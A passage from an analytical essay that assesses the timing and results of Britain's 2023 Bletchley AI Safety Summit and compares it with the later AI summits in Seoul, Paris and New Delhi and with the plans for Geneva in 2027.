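Others had the same doubt that week. Alex Davies-Jones of Labour told PoliticsHome that her contacts in the technology industry feared a "damp squib", and a senior Conservative MP liked the idea but was sceptical about its effect. The consultancy Global Counsel had found that people in politics, business and universities were highly critical of the focus on frontier AI, and campaigners made the same complaint in their open letter. An EU official said that the G7's work had seemed to cover the subject well enough, "but here we go and I think: why not?"

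### The case for speed

Clifford gave the fullest argument for the summit's timing in his evidence on 8 November. He said OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Models like it had already surprised their developers, and in 2024 OpenAI and others would release models that had cost between 10 and 100 times as much. More investment had reliably produced more capable models, he argued, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a new one would be able to do. By default, almost anyone would be able to use it, including people who wished Britain harm.

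He thought competition made this worse. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which he considered responsible. It could take that long because it had no serious rival at the time. By late 2023 it had several, and each month spent testing a new model would be a month without customers for it. The companies also lacked the secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks needed to test for the worst risks. Governments therefore had to secure a role in testing before the next models arrived.

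Clifford thought that waiting for existing international bodies would take too long. The United Nations had just set up an advisory body on AI, and he told the committee that such processes "traditionally take a long time". For the same reason, Britain had pushed for the next summit to follow in six months instead of twelve, and wanted Bengio, who shared the sense of urgency, to chair the scientific report.

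The early date also put pressure on others. Seven leading companies published their safety policies before the summit in response to Britain's overview of good practice. Mian said that the summit had given the Taskforce a milestone to work towards. Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief, wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that deadlines matter in bureaucracies and that the big technology companies are as bureaucratic as governments. He also suggested that the summit had hurried the White House into publishing its AI policy that week. The timing fits his suggestion, but there is no direct evidence for it, and the Americans had been working on the subject since at least July.

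### What arrived in 2024

Clifford was wrong about the size of the new models. Ten times $60 million is $600 million, and no model released in 2024 is known to have cost that much to train. Most developers keep such figures private, but the public ones support this conclusion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The computing Meta reported using for Llama 3.1, its largest model that year, was less than twice the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI built a much larger successor, GPT-4.5, but didn't release it until February 2025.

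Clifford's predictions about what the models could do were more accurate. The models improved steadily through the year, and in September OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. It was far stronger than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Most of that improvement came from a new training method, not from the scale Clifford had described. This tends to support his other point, that nobody could predict what the next models would be able to do.

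His view that existing institutions were slower was correct for the United Nations, whose advisory body published its final report in September 2024, after the summer in which he had expected the new models. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules for general-purpose models took effect only a year later. The G7, however, moved just as fast as the summit's organizers. It agreed a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct on 30 October 2023, as ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* notes. That was two days before Bletchley opened and less than six months after the G7's leaders had started the process. But the G7 did not include China, and its code gave governments no part in testing.

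British testers were ready before the summer of 2024. Almost eight months after the Taskforce began, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had started testing advanced models before their release. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) said it had more than 30 technical researchers by spring 2024. The summit was only partly responsible for this progress. Three companies had promised Britain early access in June 2023, before Clifford's appointment, and were still negotiating the detailed agreements when he gave evidence in November.

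The argument for urgency holds, though in a weaker form. Better models did come in 2024, and it was useful to have testers in place. But Clifford told the committee that most observers expected the new models "next summer", so a summit in January or February 2024 would also have been early enough.

### Summer hopes and November results

Clifford told the MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. By that standard they had done very well. He listed four further results, which he placed "at the upper end" of their hopes:

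- In the declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a first shared account of frontier AI and its risks, though it placed no formal obligations on them.
- For the scientific report, experts nominated by the governments would work under Bengio to summarise existing research, without making recommendations.
- Under the testing agreement, nine developers said that governments could test their next models for extreme risks before release, although Clifford accepted that any of them could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".
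- South Korea and France would hold further summits.

He was hardly a neutral judge, since he had helped to organise the event, and only he and his colleagues knew what they had hoped for in the summer. Ministers' public statements at the time were more ambitious. The UK government announced in June that participants would "agree safety measures". That month Sunak also said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to the government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*. The summit produced no regulation, and the testing agreement is the only result that comes close to a safety measure.

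Politicians exaggerate in speeches, and Clifford may well have described accurately what officials privately expected. The five objectives from September are a better standard, because the government wrote them down before it knew the results. The summit met all five to some degree, but the government had worded them so loosely, with phrases such as "a forward process" and "areas for potential collaboration", that it would have been hard to fail.

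### Two outside verdicts

Gill changed his mind within a fortnight. He wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that, two weeks earlier, the package of announcements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". Clifford used almost the same phrase, but it counts for more from Gill, who had no part in the summit and had publicly doubted it. Still, Gill was comparing the results with expectations from late October, when the press was full of stories about who was not coming. He also called the summit's aims narrow, thought that other countries had "humoured" Britain's wish to lead as much as embraced it, and suspected that British influence on AI might already have peaked.

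In October Gill had proposed a much harder test, which was that the gamble would have succeeded if, in three years' time, Britain was at the forefront of an international scientific network that set the global agenda. He gave his November verdict about three years before that test could be applied.

Martin was warmer, calling the summit "a very good idea which was, overall, very well executed". He conceded that the agreements had little detail and that governments such as Nigeria's and Brazil's would want a greater say in future, and he thought Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk after the summit was silly. By "executed" he seems to have meant that the right people came and began a useful conversation. He doesn't discuss the consultation, the research or the timetable, so he is praising the event more than the preparation.

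Martin also argues that the alternative to Bletchley was no summit at all, since Britain had not competed with other countries to host it, as bidders do for the Olympic Games. This is a good answer to critics who wanted a different country to hold a better meeting, but a weaker one to those who wanted Britain to hold the same meeting a few months later.

### If the summit had met in February

If Sunak had chosen late February 2024, the lead time would have nearly doubled, and the summit would still have come before the models that Clifford expected in the summer. DSIT could have heard from all four learned and industry bodies before writing the programme, and outside scientists could have checked the Taskforce's results. The response to the white paper would have been out for a few weeks. Clifford called the access agreements with the first three companies "hugely complex", but lawyers might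 have finished them by then, and the leaders could have discussed signed terms.

Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, about six months after Bletchley. If the summit had been delayed until February, the same six-month interval would have pushed the report to August, after several of that year's important models had come out.

Much of the criticism would have applied just as well to a summit held in February, because it concerned choices that did not result from the timetable. The government had chosen a narrow subject and a small meeting. It wanted China to sign the declaration, which kept the text general, and it wanted voluntary promises from the companies, which it could get without legislation.

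Short notice may only partly explain why some leaders did not attend. With more notice, German chancellor Olaf Scholz might have been able to make time. But PoliticsHome reported that he was displeased that Sunak had not visited Germany since becoming prime minister, and extra months would have helped with that only if Sunak had visited during them.

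## What later AI summits with more time to prepare show

South Korea, France and India have each held a summit in the series Britain started, and each had longer to prepare. Their summits are a rough test of how much short notice explains the absent leaders and narrow guest list at Bletchley. If short notice was the main cause, the later hosts should have attracted more leaders and invited a wider range of people.

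At Bletchley, South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits, so their lead times run from 2 November 2023. India's runs from 11 February 2025, when Macron's office confirmed that India would host the summit after Paris, according to NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025).

| Summit | Lead time | Countries | Leaders taking part | Size | Endorsement of the final statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
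| Bletchley, November 2023 | 147 days | 28 | Six, three of them by video | About 150 people | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 201 days | About 30 invited | Online only; Yoon, Sunak, Trudeau and Kishida among them | A leaders' session of under two hours and a day for ministers | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | 466 days | More than 100 | Macron, Modi and von der Leyen among those present | More than 1,000 people | 58 countries, without the United States or Britain |
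| New Delhi, February 2026 | 370 days | About 118 | More than 20 | About 250,000 people expected, including visitors to a trade fair | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

The two summits in the table with at least a year's notice were far larger than the other two, but four summits are too few to isolate the effect of notice when so much else changed. Britain had organised a closed meeting about the dangers of frontier AI. France added jobs, culture and investment, and India built its summit around development and held a trade fair alongside it. The American presidency changed hands between Seoul and Paris. Later hosts could also start from their predecessors' contacts and texts, which Clifford and Black did not have.

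The French figure of fifteen months also overstates how long the organisers had planned to take. Sunak had promised a summit every six months, which would have put the Paris meeting in about November 2024. Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024) reported that the French government had postponed it to 2025, so roughly three of the fifteen months came from the delay.

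### More notice and the same vice president

Seoul had 54 more days to prepare than Bletchley but attracted less senior people. Medicine Hat News (2024) reported that both governments and technology companies sent less important representatives. Three weeks before the summit, Reuters' sources expected far fewer leaders and ministers to attend. Brazil was hesitating because it was hosting a G20 event that week, and the Canadian and Dutch governments said they would not attend.

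That report was too pessimistic about Canada and the Netherlands, which both signed the ministers' statement. Trudeau joined the leaders' session by video, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. He had missed Bletchley, so this is modest evidence that his schedule, rather than an objection to the subject, kept him away in 2023. But the Seoul session was much easier to attend. According to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders met online for an hour and 42 minutes, and Kishida took part by video message.

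The organisers had always called Seoul a "mini summit", a stopgap before the next full meeting in France. Its low attendance is therefore weak evidence of how notice affects turnout, though it does show that 54 extra days of notice could not make up for a format that gave leaders no reason to travel.

The American record is better evidence. Kamala Harris represented the United States at Bletchley and spoke at the Seoul session, as photographs in BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024) show. Paris gave more than three times as much notice as Bletchley, and a different president was in office, but the United States again sent its vice president, JD Vance. Biden may have had a scheduling conflict in November 2023, but an American president would quite possibly have stayed home even without one.

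China and France became more involved after Bletchley. China sent a vice-minister to Bletchley and a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris. Macron missed Bletchley, hosted the Paris summit and then travelled to New Delhi to speak at the opening ceremony of the summit there. Longer notice would have made that trip easier to arrange, but by then he also had a stake in the series, having co-chaired the Paris summit with Modi.

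Extra notice beyond about a year seems to have made little difference. India had 96 fewer days to prepare than France and still attracted at least as many countries.

### The guest list that survived to Seoul

The narrow guest list is easier to judge because the Seoul organisers could have changed it. They knew about the complaints of autumn 2023 and had more than six months to respond. According to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, they still followed the same invitation list. They also repeated the arrangement that kept China out of the leaders' session.

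Mexico and New Zealand joined the countries endorsing the ministers' statement in Seoul, while Brazil, China and Ireland, which had all signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not endorse it. The list was no broader than Bletchley's. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its officials evidently still wanted a small group of governments with an inner circle of allies. This strengthens the case that Britain kept the Bletchley summit narrow mostly on purpose.

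France and India chose to hold a different kind of summit from Bletchley, and having more time to prepare probably helped them do it. The French organisers ran open working groups and affiliated events in the months before the Paris summit, which Clifford could hardly have fitted into ten weeks. A host with five months could perhaps have invited a hundred governments, but few of them would have had time to contribute much.

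A long guest list can make agreement harder. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, called the event "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It recommended working out solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings before taking them to the big gatherings. Clifford made a similar argument for inviting only about a hundred people.

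### Wider endorsement of weaker texts

All 28 countries at Bletchley, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. None of the later hosts matched that. In Seoul, the leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), came from ten countries and the EU, and China did not endorse the broader statement by ministers. France spent more than a year preparing the Paris summit, where 58 countries signed, including China. The United States refused, as did Britain, which had started the series. The British government said the text did not go far enough on global governance or deal adequately with national security.

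India did better, with the United States, China and Britain all endorsing the New Delhi declaration. The Indian government first counted 88 countries and international organisations, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) then reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. Two of the 91 are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The other 89 are countries, which matches the figure in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so roughly three-quarters of them signed.

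The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) committed its signatories to little. The text reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". The signatories mostly "take note of" frameworks and playbooks that others had written. The Bletchley Declaration was also non-binding, but it described a danger that its signatories agreed on.

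More time did not make the Indian negotiations finish on schedule either. Most people expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The British had published theirs on the first day. Bloomberg also reported that a security lockdown before Modi's visit left delegates in New Delhi stranded without food or water. These problems show that a year's notice doesn't guarantee a smooth summit, but not that the Indian organisers planned badly, since an event for 250,000 people is much harder to run than one for 150.

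The firmest promises in the series arguably came from the Seoul summit, which had the second-shortest preparation. Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and so promised to present plans by the Paris summit for managing the risks of their models. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. These promises were voluntary, but they specified who would do what. The Seoul organisers could be this specific partly because they were building on groundwork done for Bletchley six months earlier. The most concrete result of the Paris summit was a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a foundation that supports open data and software.

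As the summits grew, their texts gained more signatures but became vaguer. Lead time doesn't explain either trend very well. A text that almost 90 governments can accept will usually be weaker than one written for 28, and the hosts in Paris and New Delhi were less interested in safety than Sunak had been.

### Civil society at the bigger summits

Campaigners kept complaining as the summits grew. The Seoul summit had reused Bletchley's list, so it was to be expected that, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* reported, questions remained about who the organisers were including and which risks they put first.

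The Paris summit was more open than Bletchley. Christy Hoffman, the head of the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, spoke there about the danger that AI would deepen inequality, whereas the Bletchley organisers had not listed any unions. The European consumer organisation BEUC and the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed the final statement alongside governments.

Yet Chatham House reported concerns that the organisers of the largest summit, held a year later, were sidelining civil society, and it expected some groups to go to fringe events instead. An article in the American publication TechPolicy.Press argued that the leaders' plenary and a round table for chief executives put multinational companies on a par with governments. Union leaders and human rights defenders had no comparable platform.

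This complaint differs from the one in the open letter to Sunak. In 2023 campaigners could not get into the summit, but by 2026 they could get in easily enough and instead doubted that anybody with power would be in the same room. More time to prepare can help guests who need visas and travel money, but it does not help a union leader whom the host does not want to put in front of the heads of government.

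### The Oxford memo

Some organisers of the early summits wanted a more settled system. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* is a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, dated January 2025 and published a week before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Henry de Zoete, who had led the work on Bletchley from Downing Street. Representatives of earlier summits' organisers also took part in a workshop for it. The memo is therefore well informed but hardly detached, and its praise for the first two summits may be biased.

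The authors called the series an "improvised sequence of summits" that depended heavily on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly. Governments had no agreed way of choosing the next host, and the choice of guests and subjects changed with each one. The memo proposed several remedies:

- Countries would bid to host, with the summit moving between regions where possible, and a core group would choose the winner two years ahead.
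- The previous, current and next hosts would work together, an arrangement known as a troika.
- A small, semi-permanent secretariat would stay in place from one summit to the next, while each host added its own staff.
- The main group of AI powers and companies would deal with the most advanced systems on one track, and a wider set of countries would discuss AI's public benefits on another.
- Officials and ministers would hold technical meetings between the annual summits.

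They also saw an advantage in improvisation. Each host could shape the event around its own interests, which gave its leader a reason to put effort into it, and that effort helped get promises from other governments and companies. Strict rules might reduce that effort. Sunak's close interest in Bletchley fits this argument.

Some countries sent their leaders to Bletchley, and others sent much lower-ranking officials. The paper attributes this only partly to short notice, and points to the G20, where everyone knows that leaders are supposed to come. Bletchley had no such custom, and inviting countries earlier would not have created one.

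The two-year rule could not have applied to Bletchley, because someone would have had to choose Britain as host in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule makes sense for an established series, but the first meeting about a sudden development will nearly always be rushed.

More preparation time can also mean longer gaps between summits, a problem the memo's timetable only partly addresses. The gap has grown from under seven months before Seoul to almost nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi. After Paris, de Zoete argued for summits every six months because new models were now coming out every quarter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* quoted him as saying "We can't wait 12 months". Governments can hold summits that often and still give hosts long notice only if they line up several hosts at once, or if much of the work takes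 place at technical meetings between summits.

### The hosts for 2027 and 2028

Governments have since followed the advice about notice more closely than the rest. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) stated the government's intention on 25 June 2025, almost exactly two years before the summit is due to open in Geneva. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed the plan in New Delhi. Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 and co-chair the Geneva summit. Co-chairing gives the two hosts something like the overlap that the memo recommended.

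Switzerland has had more time to prepare its summit than Clifford and Black had for Bletchley. Swissinfo reported that the government had settled the funding by January 2026. In July, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), it announced the exact dates, 21 and 22 June 2027. That was 350 days ahead, compared with 69 for Bletchley. In August it named Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. She will have had 313 days in the post by the opening, compared with 83 for Clifford and Black. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the planned cost at nearly six million francs, about a fifth of what DSIT spent on Bletchley, although Geneva already has conference halls and summit budgets tend to rise.

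If attendance depends mainly on how much notice invitees get, the Geneva summit should be very well attended. It will be a better test of this than Paris or New Delhi, because its hosts also set the dates early.

The memo's other proposals have made less progress. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a follow-up published on 15 July 2026, Velasco and colleagues welcomed the growth of the summits and the naming of hosts up to 2028. But they found that the series still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy. They again called for two tracks and a more durable secretariat, so that a bigger public event would not crowd out the work on frontier AI.

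### Gill's test, three years on

On 26 October 2023, Matthew Gill wrote that the test of Sunak's gamble would be whether, in three years, Britain was at the forefront of a network and secretariat setting the global agenda for AI. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body through which governments commission and approve assessments of climate research. Sunak had proposed something similar for AI that same day. Gill's three years ended on 26 October 2026.

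The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, hosts the report's secretariat, according to *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. A British minister appointed Bengio to chair the report and extended his term by a year for the 2026 edition. Bengio decides the report's final scope and chooses the writers.

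DSIT also agreed to pay £720,000 to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, to employ the people who produced that edition. This was another direct award, made nearly 18 months after Bletchley on the grounds that the writers needed to answer to Bengio. It is another reason to doubt that haste explained the direct awards of 2023. The contract covered only one edition and was due to end on 31 March 2026, so it does not determine who will run the next edition.

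The arrangement resembles the IPCC more in purpose than in structure. The IPCC belongs to its member governments, which elect its leaders, while a single government appoints the chair of the AI report and houses its staff. That probably helped Bengio's team start quickly. It also gives other governments less of a stake in the result, and Chatham House noted that the United States did not back the 2026 edition. The UN has been setting up its own scientific panel. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries.

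Britain has done worse on the part of the test about the global agenda. It would not sign the Paris statement, and the New Delhi declaration, which it did sign, does not mention the safety report. On Gill's terms, the gamble has half succeeded. Britain has been running the closest thing AI has to an IPCC, but the governments at the summits have moved on to other subjects.
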